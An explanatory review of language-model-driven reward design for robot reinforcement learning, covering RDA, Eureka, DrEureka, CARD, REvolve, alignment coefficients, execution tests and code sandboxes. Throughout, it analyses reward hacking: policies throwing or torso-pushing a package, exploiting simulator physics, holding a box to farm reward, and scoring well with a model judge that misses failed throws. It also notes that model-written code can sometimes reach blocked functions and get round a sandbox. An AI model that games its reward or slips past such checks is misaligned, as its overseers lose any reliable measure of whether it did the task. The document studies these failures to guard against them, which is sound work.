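1. The model GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks (seven for the package) and writes several reward functions, each a weighted sum with terms for the subtasks.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each function, and the system records three trajectories per policy.
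3. GPT-5 looks at images from each trajectory, along with the values of the reward terms, and gives every subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 with an explanation.
4. The system keeps the reward function with the highest average score. GPT-5 then revises the subtasks where needed and rewrites the code to fix the failures it described.

In one iteration, the humanoid pushed the package by leaning its torso against it. The subtask already specified both hands on the package, but GPT-5 noted the weak hand contact and revised the subtask to require that both hands stay in contact throughout. GPT-5 also multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so pushing with the torso earned little reward.

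The humanoid's success rate reached 100% within the first two of five iterations, while its rating for following the instruction was only 0.30 out of 1. That rating rose to 0.68 by the end of the search. A search guided by success alone would not have ranked the later versions above the early ones, because the early ones already had a perfect score.

Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and four whole-body tasks for a humanoid. They compared it with Eureka, using the same language model and computing budget, and with the benchmarks' human-written rewards. A fourth condition used the success test itself as the reward. They measured what they call alignment by having GPT-4.1 rate videos of each policy from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the instruction, then rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1.

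| Reward | Tabletop: alignment | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Success test only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

(In their text, Lee and colleagues give 0.25 and 0.08 for human-written rewards on the humanoid tasks, but their per-task results average to the figures shown here.)

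On the humanoid tasks, ranking by success puts Eureka first and ranking by alignment puts RDA first. The individual tasks vary a lot:

| Humanoid task | RDA: alignment | RDA: success | Eureka: alignment | Eureka: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Deliver the package | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Open a door and exit | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Basketball layup | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

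On the package task, the two systems differ by five points in success but by 38 points in alignment. Lee and colleagues write that the human-written reward also led the humanoid to kick or throw the package successfully, but their per-task results show a success rate of zero for that reward. So only Eureka's reward is a clear case of reaching the goal by the wrong method.

A tabletop task shows the same problem. When the robot arm had to stand a peg upright, RDA, Eureka and the human-written reward all reached 100% success, but their alignment ratings were 1.00, 0.46 and 0.96, respectively. A search using only the success rate would have had to choose among the three at random, even though Eureka's reward was much less aligned than the other two, if the ratings are right.

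### How far to trust a model as judge

The basketball result is a reason to doubt some of the ratings. RDA's policy got a perfect alignment rating, which is supposed to mean that the robot achieved every goal, but it never scored a basket. Lee and colleagues explain that the rewards for catching the ball kept the policy from learning to throw it. GPT-4.1 apparently failed to detect that the throw was missing or unsuccessful. Without this task, RDA's lead over Eureka in humanoid alignment shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14. RDA also got a perfect rating for plugging in a charger, although it succeeded in only 67% of episodes.

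RDA has an advantage on this measure because a vision-language model also selected its rewards. To reduce bias, Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-5 for the final ratings, but two models from the same company may make similar mistakes. Both also work from still images, which contain little information about force, so a policy that only looks right could score well with both.

GPT-5 is prompted to use the reward values when it classifies success, so its scores also depend partly on the reward code. In the package code, the "hand contact" term measures how close each hand is to a point on the back of the package, so a hand that hovers there without touching still earns a high reward. A mistake in the reward code could therefore raise GPT-5's score for the policy trained with that code.

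The visual analysis still seems useful. On the package and charger tasks, Lee and colleagues added it to a version of Eureka that continued training from the previous iteration's best policy. Average alignment rose from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. The judge and the success test also make different mistakes. The success test missed the thrown package and the judge missed the failed layup, so a search that required high scores on both measures would have rejected these two policies.

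### Scores that rise only in simulation

A policy can also raise its fitness score through behaviour that works only in the simulator. *DrEureka* gives this as the reason for its safety instructions. In simulation, a robot can often score higher by over-exerting its motors or moving unnaturally, so a search guided by the simulated score tends to favour reward functions without safety terms.

In the walking task, the robot dog should move forward at 2 metres per second. The fitness score adds up the following quantity over all steps, where v is the forward speed:

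exp(−(v − 2)² / 0.25)

In simulation, the policy from the search without safety instructions ran at 1.83 m/s, and the policy from the search with them ran at 1.70 m/s. At constant speed, these would earn fitness scores of about 0.89 and 0.70 per step, so the first clearly scores higher. But the first policy made the robot drag its hip and three of its feet along the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line with this policy, while it walked at 1.21 m/s with the other.

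The safety instructions change what the language model writes, but the search still selects reward functions by the same score. DrEureka does not add safety terms by hand after the search, because someone would have to define them and a badly scaled term could make the robot too cautious to move well. But the language model could satisfy the instructions with safety terms so small that they hardly matter, and such a function would score higher if its policy ran faster.

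Another option is to change the score so that it stops rewarding extremes. In DrEureka's cube-turning task, the score stops rising once the cube turns at 0.25 radians per second, so a policy gains nothing by spinning it faster or exploiting the simulator's sometimes extreme speed readings. This approach works only for extremes the designer has anticipated.

Searching longer can make a flawed score more misleading. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the MLREF group) shows this with protein design. The researchers trained a model to predict how brightly variants of a fluorescent protein glow, using variants close to the natural one, and then searched for variants with high predictions. As the search moved away from the training data, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. Their system uses predictions only to decide which candidates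 to test. A candidate must pass a real evaluation before the system can base new ones on it.

### The best of 80

Even when the score measures the right thing, a search that picks the highest score tends to pick a reward function whose score was raised by chance. Training a policy twice with the same reward function can give different success rates, because the policy starts from random weights and explores at random.

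Suppose 80 reward functions would each lead to 70% success on average, but results vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the variation follows a normal distribution and each function is tested once, the highest of the 80 scores will on average be about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, or 82%. Training again with the winning function would still lead to 70% success on average.

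One Eureka run generates 80 reward functions, though they aren't equally good or independent, because later ones revise earlier ones. Five runs generate 400, and the corresponding figure for 400 equal candidates is about 3 standard deviations.

In practice, reward functions differ in quality and the score may also have a consistent bias, so it helps to split it into three parts:

score = quality at the intended task + consistent error + random noise

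Consistent error includes the credit a policy gets under a success rate for throwing the box. Suppose the three parts vary independently across the 80 functions, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The winner then scores about 21 points above average, with about 7 from each part. Training the winner again removes the 7 points of noise. Half of the remaining 14 come from consistent error, and more retraining won't remove them, because a policy that throws the box will throw it every time. If the parts vary by different amounts, each contributes in proportion to its variance.

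The share of noise depends on the task. In the study by Wang and colleagues, it was small on DoorKey-8×8 but about half on KeyCorridor. Roughly half of a winner's apparent lead on KeyCorridor might therefore disappear in a retest.

Choosing the highest score is still sensible if nothing else is known about the functions. The mistake is to report the winning score as an estimate of how well the reward function works. The main systems avoid this to different degrees:

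| System | What selects the reward | How the researchers test the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, Ma and colleagues | Fitness score | Five new training runs, same score |
| R²E, Chang and colleagues | Fitness score | Five random seeds, same score |
| RDA, Lee and colleagues | GPT-5's subtask scores | Success rate and GPT-4.1's ratings, three seeds |
| *DrEureka* | Fitness score in simulation | Trials on the real robot |

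Eureka's new training runs remove the luck of the original run, but the reported scores still involve some selection. Ma and colleagues save ten versions of the policy during each run and report the highest score among them. Every method gets ten versions, so comparisons between methods are fair in that respect. But taking the maximum raises all the scores, and it favours reward functions whose policies fluctuate during training.

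Eureka and R²E each use the same metric to select and to report, so their retests can detect a lucky score but not a consistent error. A measure the search never used is more informative. In the box example, the designer could select by success rate and then check how much of the distance the box travelled in the robot's grip. DrEureka's real-world trials are a strong test of this kind. DrEureka couldn't fairly compare its 16 final policies in simulation, because each had trained under different simulated physics, so it tested all of them on the real robot. It reports both the average speed (1.66 m/s) and the best policy's speed (1.83 m/s).

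### Rewards that fit one learning algorithm

A reward function can also get the highest fitness score because it suits the particular algorithm that trained the policies. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. They define a reward function as overfitted to one training set-up if another function does worse in that set-up but better across a wider range of set-ups.

Changing the algorithm scrambled their ranking of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, much as changing the discount factor did in the first section. They used four standard algorithms to train agents on each of 107 reward functions that experts had written during the study. The rank correlation was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for PPO and A2C, which both adjust action probabilities directly.

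In the most striking case, agents trained with the DDQN algorithm were fed for an average of 232,055 of a million training steps, while A2C agents with the same reward function were fed for 107. When Booth and colleagues repeated the comparison 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C (the midpoints of the reported intervals). The difference was still large and statistically significant, but about half its original size. Some shrinkage was to be expected, since they had chosen this function for its extreme difference.

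Experts overfitted their rewards by hand as well. Of the 22 who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried another function that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. One expert dropped a function that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

These failures mostly reflect agents that didn't learn, but changing the training set-up can also expose an exploit. Under the original box-carrying code, prompt delivery earns the higher discounted return with a discount factor of 0.95, but holding the box earns more with 0.99. A search that trains with 0.95 could therefore find a perfect success rate for this code and select it. A policy later trained with the same code at 0.99 may never deliver the box.

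Overfitting matters less if the designer only wants the trained policy, because that policy has already learned and no other algorithm needs to learn from the same code. Overfitting does matter for anyone who publishes the reward code, reuses it on a different robot, or uses it to compare algorithms. Booth and colleagues studied only one small grid world, with reward functions of just four numbers, so the effect may be smaller or larger elsewhere.

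### When selecting by the score is right

If the fitness score measures exactly what the designer wants, it is correct to choose the reward function that scores highest, even if that function looks strange. In Hungry Thirsty, the designer only wants the agent to be fed on as many steps as possible, and the score counts those steps, so an agent can't raise its score by doing the wrong thing.

Some searches outside reinforcement learning come close to this ideal. Liu and colleagues give the example of AlphaEvolve, in which a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous method. An exact algebraic check confirms that a procedure is correct, and the score is the number of multiplications. If the checking program has no bugs, a longer search can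 only find better procedures.

Selecting rewards by an imperfect fitness score can also be safer than training a policy on that score. Training adjusts the policy over millions of steps to raise its reward, whereas a search compares fitness scores only 80 times, so the search has fewer chances to find behaviour that the score overrates. This advantage shrinks if the reward code includes the fitness score. Lee and colleagues prompted the model in both RDA and Eureka to add a large bonus for meeting the benchmark's success condition, so the policy that threw the package may have received this bonus during training as well as a high score afterwards.

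One objection is that anyone who can design a good fitness measure could arguably design a good reward function just as easily, which would make reward search unnecessary. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg dilemma.

The evidence suggests that training directly on the fitness score works poorly for many robot tasks. Lee and colleagues tested this on plugging in a charger, using a success test that existed before their study. Neither the human-written reward nor training on the test itself led to a single success, while RDA's rewards led to success in 67% of episodes. Training on the success test also failed on all the humanoid tasks. Chang and colleagues found something similar on a task where a robot hand turns an object. A reward given only when the task is complete led to a score of 0.06, compared with 11.4 for the human-written reward and 23.4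 for R²E's.

Recognising success is often easier than guiding a policy towards it, because a success test doesn't have to distinguish between failed attempts. Gao and colleagues point out that task metrics can be too one-dimensional to train on easily. Booth and colleagues add that some performance measures can't be rewritten as a reward for each step.

The objection holds on easier tasks. A robot arm trained on the success test alone pushed or pulled a cube to a target in every episode. In Hungry Thirsty, the performance measure was the best of the 107 reward functions for both PPO and A2C, so searching them would not have found a better reward for either algorithm.

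The objection is also hard to answer for tasks such as driving, where people recognise good behaviour but struggle to define it. A success test for reaching the destination is easy to write but would leave out most of what makes someone a good driver. Hazra and colleagues therefore use people's choices between videos of the trained policies as the fitness score.

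## Why can a reward pass a preference check and still be exploited?

The fastest preference checks don't require training a new policy. They score recorded trajectories with the reward code and compare the resulting ranking with supplied judgements of which trajectories are better. REvolve uses a slower check that compares videos of trained policies.

A check on recorded trajectories only covers behaviour that some earlier policy or person produced. It can also compare trajectories by a different quantity from the one training maximises. The box-carrying reward code passes one such check, although training on it favours holding the box over delivering it.

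### How CARD decides whether to train a policy

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system that uses a preference check to avoid training policies on unpromising reward functions. GPT-4 writes one reward function at a time. CARD always trains a policy on the first function, then records 100 trajectories and sorts them into successes and failures.

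After GPT-4 revises the function, CARD runs a check called *Trajectory Preference Evaluation*. It recalculates the rewards along the stored trajectories using the new code. The function is *order-preserving* if every success has a higher average reward per step than every failure:

min over successes of (1/T) Σ γᵗrₜ > max over failures of (1/T) Σ γᵗrₜ

Here T is the length of the trajectory. In practice, CARD uses a looser rule and passes the function if, more than 80% of the time, successes have higher averages than failures.

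If the function passes, CARD trains a policy on it and adds the new trajectories to the stored set. If it fails, CARD skips the training and sends GPT-4 the share of comparisons that were correct and details of one success and one failure.

Each skipped training run saves between half an hour and four hours on a single graphics processor, depending on the task. Sun and colleagues don't report how many runs the check skipped. They used two rounds of revision, so by their description the check applied to only one run per task. Most of CARD's savings over Eureka come from writing fewer functions. CARD needs three calls to the language model, compared with 96 for Eureka, and it used about 14,000 tokens (word fragments) per task, compared with 663,000.

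Sun and colleagues tested CARD on 12 simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer or pushing a chair. Its success rates matched or exceeded those of Eureka, Text2Reward and Language to Rewards on all 12. They were similar to or better than those of expert-written rewards on ten, including three where they were clearly better.

These results are for the whole system, but some evidence suggests that the check itself helps. On a door-unlocking task, GPT-4's first revision made no difference. After feedback from the check, GPT-4 added a large reward for completing the task, and success rose sharply. Removing this feedback also lowered performance in tests on three tasks.

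### Average reward and total reward

CARD compares averages because success often ends the episode, so a failed trajectory can accumulate more reward than a successful one just by lasting longer. Sun and colleagues treat this as a distortion to correct for. The table shows how the correction affects the box example, without discounting.

| Behaviour | Length | Total reward | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
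| Delivers at step 20 | 20 | 6.5 | 0.325 |
| Holds the box, delivers at step 100 | 100 | 14.5 | 0.145 |
| Holds the box, never delivers | 100 | 9.5 | 0.095 |
| Never finds the box | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The average rewards for all four behaviours are in the order the designer wants, so the code passes the check. But training maximises the total reward, and holding the box earns 9.5 compared with 6.5 for prompt delivery. The policy exploits this code by making the episode last longer, and averaging removes the effect of episode length. With a discount factor of 0.99, the code still passes and prompt delivery still has the lower return.

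The check would also pass much worse code. If the delivery reward were only 0.5, delivering promptly would average 0.1 per step, still above the 0.095 for holding.

The average is the wrong measure here because delivery ends the episode. It would be right if the agent received a new box after every delivery, since the agent could then make five deliveries in 100 steps and earn 32.5, far more than by holding one box.

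Averaging rewards over steps can also make the check reject a good reward function. Suppose the agent receives −1 at every step until it delivers the box. Delivering it in 20 steps totals −20, while failing for 100 steps totals −100, so training favours fast delivery. But both trajectories average −1 per step, so the reward function fails the check, which requires successes to score higher than failures.

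A function can also meet the 0.8 threshold while ranking some exploits above every success. Suppose the stored set contains 50 successes and 50 failures, and eight of the failures are exploits with higher averages than any success. If the other 42 failures rank below every success, 84% of the comparisons are correct and the function passes. Training could then turn those rare exploits into the policy's normal behaviour.

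CARD can still catch such failures after a reward passes the check, because it then trains a policy with that reward. In the box example, GPT-4 would receive a success rate of 0% and a large total for the contact reward, which together indicate the problem. This feedback wouldn't help with the humanoid that threw its package, because a check based on the same success test would count the throws as good trajectories.

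### A robot that grasped but did not lift

One of CARD's tasks closely resembles the box example. A robot arm had to lift a cube by 20 centimetres, and GPT-4's first reward function gave 0.5 for each step the arm grasped the cube and 1 for each step the cube was at the target height. In an evaluation during training, the policy never lifted the cube to the target but averaged 77 per episode from the grasp reward, equivalent to grasping the cube for about 155 of the 200 steps.

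The policy may have been at an early stage of training and not yet learned to lift the cube. But if success ended the episode, the reward also favored grasping over lifting. With this task's discount factor of 0.85, grasping indefinitely earns a discounted return of about 3.3, while lifting the cube immediately earns about 1.5. The problem showed up in the success rate. The preference check wasn't involved, because CARD doesn't apply it to the first reward function.

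The check did reject the next two versions. Under the first revision, the successful example trajectory averaged −1.64 per step, lower than the failed one's −0.17. The totals were also in the wrong order, at −170 and −33, so the rejection seems to have prevented a pointless training run.

However, the numbers for the successful trajectory are odd. In the second revision, GPT-4 halved the penalties for distance and large movements, multiplied the lifting weight by five, and left the grasp reward unchanged. The trajectory's total went from −170.08 to −85.04, which is exactly half. Grasping and lifting therefore seem to have contributed nothing to either total, although the task is to grasp and lift a cube. There was probably a mistake in the recording, the success label or the recalculation of the rewards. This is only one example from a larger set, but it shows that a preference check can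 go wrong even without an exploit.

The second revision also has a flaw that this pair of trajectories doesn't reveal. It gives ten times the cube's height in metres at every step, plus 0.5 for grasping. An arm that held the cube one centimetre below the target would earn about 2.4 per step, minus small penalties, for as long as it stayed there. If success ends the episode, hovering like this would earn much more reward than finishing. Unlike holding the box, hovering also has a high average reward per step, so CARD's check could catch it if the stored set included an example.

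### Comparing experts with random agents

In *Code as Reward* (Venuto, Islam and colleagues, 2024), a vision-language model takes images of the starting state and the goal, divides the task into subtasks, and writes a program that detects when each subtask is complete. Every program must report completion in each of two stored expert trajectories, and in less than a chosen percentage of 100 stored trajectories from an agent acting at random. If a program fails, the model tries again.

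Across five sets of tasks, the model made 59 failed attempts before it had 20 working programs, although some of these failed an earlier test of whether the program could find the object at all, rather than this check. The random trajectories help catch programs that report success too easily. For example, a program that reports a delivery whenever the box moves would pass on the expert trajectories, but a random agent would probably bump into the box often enough to expose the error.

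Neither the expert nor the random trajectories are likely to include one in which the agent holds the box until time runs out. The expert delivers the box, and a random agent almost never holds it that long. Even with a 90% chance of keeping hold of the box at each step, it would last 95 steps in a row only about once in 22,000 attempts. Exploits often take as much practice to learn as the task itself, so 100 random trajectories provide little evidence about them.

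The form of the subtask rewards in *Code as Reward* gives some protection against exploitation, because the agent can collect each reward only once per episode, as with the one-time DoorKey bonuses.

Venuto and colleagues also tested whether their rewards could rank policies on three robot tasks. They used an expert policy, two weaker versions that took random actions 30% or 50% of the time, and a fully random policy. The rewards separated all four on one task, but the expert and the better of the weakened versions scored about the same on the other two. Because the policies differ only in how often they act randomly, the test shows that the rewards can detect random actions, but not whether they can detect a policy trained to exploit them.

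### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for how well a reward function agrees with a person's ranking. Their *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* compares the person's preference for each pair of trajectories with the order of their returns. It is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

where P is the number of pairs on which the two agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts pairs that are tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ pairs that are tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means the reverse order.

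The coefficient uses returns instead of average reward per step, so it detects the problem with the box-carrying code. For the four behaviours in the table above, the designer's ranking and the undiscounted returns agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on two, so the coefficient is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Ranking by average reward per step would give a coefficient of 1.

The coefficient also accounts for the discount factor. In endless tasks with the same distribution of starting states, it doesn't change when a designer adds potential-based shaping.

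In a study in the 2025 paper, 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, using a ranking of 12 trajectories that supposedly came from a domain expert. They picked the function that led to better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also had a chart of the rankings.

That is a large improvement, but the choices were fairly clear-cut. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse function were fed for fewer than two of the 200 steps on average, compared with about 30 to 52 steps for those trained on the better one. The expert's ranking also came from the task's own performance measure, so the study assumed a correct fitness score was available.

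Muslimani and colleagues warn that a narrow set of trajectories can hide problems elsewhere, and they recommend including clearly different behaviours. They also tested how many trajectories are enough. Across 54 reward functions, coefficients from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200, and 25 trajectories raised it to 0.93. This suggests that 12 trajectories represent the 1,200 fairly well, but they sampled both sets in the same way, so an exploit missing from both wouldn't lower the correlation.

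### High agreement, failed landings

In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners designed a reward function instead of choosing one. They set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. All participants could see the returns that their weights gave to the clips, but only six also saw the coefficient.

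Policies trained with these six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63% of episodes on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference is statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but the groups are very small, and the 20% comes entirely from one participant. The individual results, sorted by coefficient, give a better idea of what the score can predict.

| Coefficient | Participant saw it? | Landed on the pad |
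|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | No | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% |
| 0.61 | No | 0% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.64 | No | 99% |
| 0.68 | No | 0% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% |

All three functions with a coefficient below 0.6 failed completely, so a low coefficient was a useful warning. A higher coefficient was less informative, since the function with 0.68 never led to a landing on the pad while the one with 0.62 always did.

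Both functions give 10 for a safe landing, −10 for a crash, 1 for each leg that touches the ground, and the same reward for approaching the pad. But the failed one also subtracts 0.1 for each step the main engine fires and another 0.1 for each step the side engine fires, so a hundred steps with both engines on would subtract 20, twice the reward for landing. It also penalizes tilting ten times as heavily as the other does.

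The engine penalties may have raised the coefficient while making the reward worse to train on. When both clips showed a failure, the expert preferred a quick crash to one that wasted fuel by hovering first. A fuel penalty helps a reward function match that preference. The coefficient gives this match the same weight as matching the preference for landing over crashing, although the second matters far more for the task.

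### The right order with the wrong amounts

Even perfect agreement on individual trajectories doesn't guarantee a good policy, because outcomes can vary between episodes. A plain success test is hackable for the same reason. The 2025 paper gives the example of a self-driving car that earns 10 for driving safely to the destination, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. This reward ranks the three outcomes correctly, so its coefficient is 1.

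Suppose a policy drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked. Most people would rather leave the car parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash. If the comparison includes this policy as a fourth option, the reward ranks one of the six pairs incorrectly and the coefficient falls to 0.67.

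Any negative reward for crashing ranks the three outcomes correctly, but only a value below −90 makes staying parked better than the risky policy. A designer can't find that threshold from judgements about single trajectories. The coefficient can include comparisons between distributions of outcomes, although people may find a 10% risk harder to judge than a video of a crash.

The same limitation applies when a computer sets the weights. Muslimani and colleagues' Soft-TAC method trains a reward model to agree with the preferences as closely as possible. They prove that, in the limit where only the order of returns matters, every reward function that ranks all the stored pairs correctly is equally good by their measure. This is useful for matching the judgements, but the stored pairs can't be used to tell which of these functions is safe to train on.

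On Lunar Lander, weights learned from all 148 comparisons led to landings on the pad in 70% of episodes, compared with 63% for participants who saw the coefficient. The difference is not statistically significant. The environment's standard reward reached 100%, so there was more to learn than the method got from the comparisons.

### People comparing trained policies

REvolve trains policies before people compare them, which avoids the problem of exploits missing from a stored set. Each generation has 16 policies, each trained on a different reward function. Ten people then each watch 20 pairs of 30- to 40-second videos and choose the better one in each pair or declare a tie. They can also tick boxes for what the policy did well or badly, and this feedback goes to GPT-4.

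Hazra and colleagues turn the choices into fitness scores with the Elo system, which is best known from chess. Every policy starts at 1500. If A and B have ratings σ_A and σ_B, A's expected result is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400))

After the comparison, A's rating changes by 32 × (result − E_A), where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A policy gains 16 points for beating one with the same rating and about 24 for beating one rated 200 points higher. Comparisons also include policies from earlier generations, so people don't have to adjust their standards as the policies improve.

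A viewer of the whole episode would notice immediately if the box-carrying policy held on to the box until time ran out, but a full round of policy training has to finish before anyone can judge the result. For the driving task, each generation took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors, and the researchers ran only two searches per task.

People who hadn't taken part in the search judged the final comparison. On the driving task, REvolve's best policy was rated 1575, and the best policy from a version of Eureka with human feedback was rated 1499. A 76-point gap corresponds to winning about 61% of comparisons. REvolve's policy came within 11 points of a human driver, which is nearly an even match.

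Hazra and colleagues also used REvolve's best reward function to train new policies in two new driving environments. In the one with heavier traffic, the policies lasted an average of 135 steps before the episode ended, while the human driver completed all 1,000. In the other, they did better, averaging 1,146 out of 1,500 steps. These results show that a reward function can earn a high rating in one setting and lead to poor driving in another. They don't show that the original judges were wrong, because both the policies and the environments were new.

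Short clips also make rare failures hard to see. A car that crashes once every ten minutes on average would show no crash in about 94% of 40-second clips. When a crash does appear, the policy loses the same number of points as it would for slightly awkward steering, because the rating records only which policy won, not by how much. Some problems, such as excessive force, aren't visible on video, and a clip from the middle of a box-holding episode might look like ordinary carrying.

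### What more comparisons can fix

Longer videos and views from several cameras would give judges a better chance of noticing exploits. Checks on stored trajectories would benefit most from including an example of the exploit. If the stored set for the box task contains only one trajectory in which the agent delivers the box promptly and one in which it never finds the box, the original code has a coefficient of 1. Adding a trajectory in which the agent holds the box lowers the coefficient to 0.33.

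The same addition doesn't change the result of CARD's check, because holding still has a lower average reward per step than delivering. New trajectories therefore help only if the check compares the quantity that training maximises, with the same discount factor and episode length. For a task that ends on success, that means comparing returns.

CARD already adds trajectories from each policy it trains, so its stored set gradually covers more kinds of failure. But GPT-4's next revision of the reward may create an incentive that no earlier policy faced. As with the error-regret mismatch, good agreement on the recorded data doesn't rule that out.

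## What do execution tests establish about reward code?

An execution test runs the reward code on chosen inputs and checks the output. It needs no stored trajectories or trained policy and usually takes a fraction of a second, so a reward search can test every function before spending hours training a policy on any of them.

The table lists common tests from weakest to strongest, with a fault that each one would miss.

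| Test | What passing establishes | A fault that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| The code parses | It is valid program text | A variable in it doesn't exist |
| It runs on sample inputs | It doesn't crash on those inputs | A missing field silently returns a default value |
| It uses only documented variables | Every name refers to something real | The number for "turn left" stands in for "move up" |
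| It returns finite values in a stated range | No tested input gives an infinite, undefined or out-of-range reward | A "penalty" shrinks as the robot spins faster |
| It returns the expected values on hand-built states | The code agrees with the tester about those states | Holding the box earns more than delivering it |
| It satisfies a property on many generated states | None of the generated states violates the property | The property leaves out a requirement, such as gentle contact |

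Doing well on one test doesn't imply doing well on another. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that when a model writes software tests, rewarding it for code that runs doesn't directly establish that the code does what it should.

Range checks mostly catch faults in unusual states. One function GPT-4 wrote for Text2Reward computes a chair's tilt as the arccosine of a number that equals 1 when the chair is upright. If rounding pushes the number slightly above 1, the result is undefined, and a single undefined reward can ruin a training update. The expert-written function has the same line. A test would find the problem only if it included a value just above 1.

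Property tests can be simple. The "angular velocity penalty" in Eureka's robot-hand code should never fall as the object spins faster, and a program could check this by comparing the penalties for random pairs of speeds. The printed code would fail almost immediately because its penalty shrinks as the speed rises.

### How often does the code fail to run?

Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 reward functions for ten robot tasks without an example in the prompt and another 100 with one, then sorted the errors by hand. Of the functions written without an example, 13% had an error, compared with 10% of those written with one. Only 3% in each group had a syntax error or mismatched array shapes. Most of the other faulty functions used an attribute that belonged to a different object or didn't exist. When Text2Reward ran the code and sent the error messages back to GPT-4, the error rate fell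 from about 10% to near zero.

Sun and colleagues compared four systems on the 12 tasks they used to test CARD:

| System | Functions that failed to run |
|---|---|
| Language to Rewards | 6% |
| CARD | 12% |
| Eureka | 17% |
| Text2Reward, without error feedback | 48% |

Language to Rewards has the lowest error rate because GPT-4 only sets the numbers for ready-made reward terms. The 48% that Sun and colleagues found for Text2Reward is much higher than the 10% to 13% that Xie and colleagues found. Sun and colleagues used a later version of GPT-4 because OpenAI had withdrawn the original, and they report that the faulty code often used undefined variables or didn't follow the required template. Error rates therefore depend on the model and prompt as much as on the system.

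CARD's lead over Eureka may not be real. CARD had errors on only four tasks, with rates of 40%, 25%, 25% and 57%. These rates match 2 failures in 5 attempts, 1 in 4, 1 in 4 and 4 in 7, which fits a single run per task with three accepted functions. On that assumption, pooling all the attempts gives 8 failures in 44, or 18%, about the same as Eureka's rate.

Text2Reward and CARD are the two systems that test and retry. When code fails, Text2Reward asks GPT-4 to repair it, while CARD discards it and asks for a new function, up to ten times. Sun and colleagues give a good reason for discarding it: a model trying to remove an error may also change the reward's logic.

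A single test call can miss errors that occur only later in an episode. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a language model to write policies instead of reward functions, and runs each program for 50 steps to catch more of these errors.

These error rates are weak evidence of whether a reward function is good. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of three models, DeepSeek V4 Pro had 29 attempts rejected: 14 because the program couldn't find a function in the response, 11 for forbidden imports, three for returning the wrong kind of value and one for an undefined name. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 had none rejected. Yet after repair, DeepSeek's functions led to higher average success than Haiku's on both DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor.

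### What does a sandbox protect?

Code from a language model could delete files, send data over the network or run forever. Most systems therefore run it in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what the code can reach.

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, describe a typical one. They search for reward functions that improve a small language model's answers to maths problems, and each function goes through four stages:

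1. A program reads the code without running it and rejects any import that isn't on a short list.
2. The code runs with most of Python's built-in functions removed.
3. The system rebuilds the function so that it can use only text matching, basic mathematics and a few constants.
4. A trial call on dummy inputs checks that the function returns a list of numbers of the right length.

The sandbox also rejects code that tries to redefine any of three fixed reward functions, which stay on throughout training, so it can protect other parts of the reward as well as the computer.

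Time limits stop code that never finishes, but the system must then handle the missing reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes model-written checkers that can be rewritten up to three times if they crash or take too long. If no rewrite works, the system drops that part of the reward and rescales the rest, so training can continue but without the requirement the checker was meant to enforce.

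Removing built-in functions does not fully contain Python code, because the code can sometimes reach blocked functions through the objects it receives. Running it in a separate process with no network access and few permissions is safer. *PYTHALAB-MERA* (2026) describes a coding agent with a list of allowed commands, time limits and output limits, but explicitly makes no claim of formal safety or formal verification. Text2Reward's functions receive the environment object itself, so a faulty line could in principle move the cube instead of just measuring its position. Giving the code a copy would prevent that.

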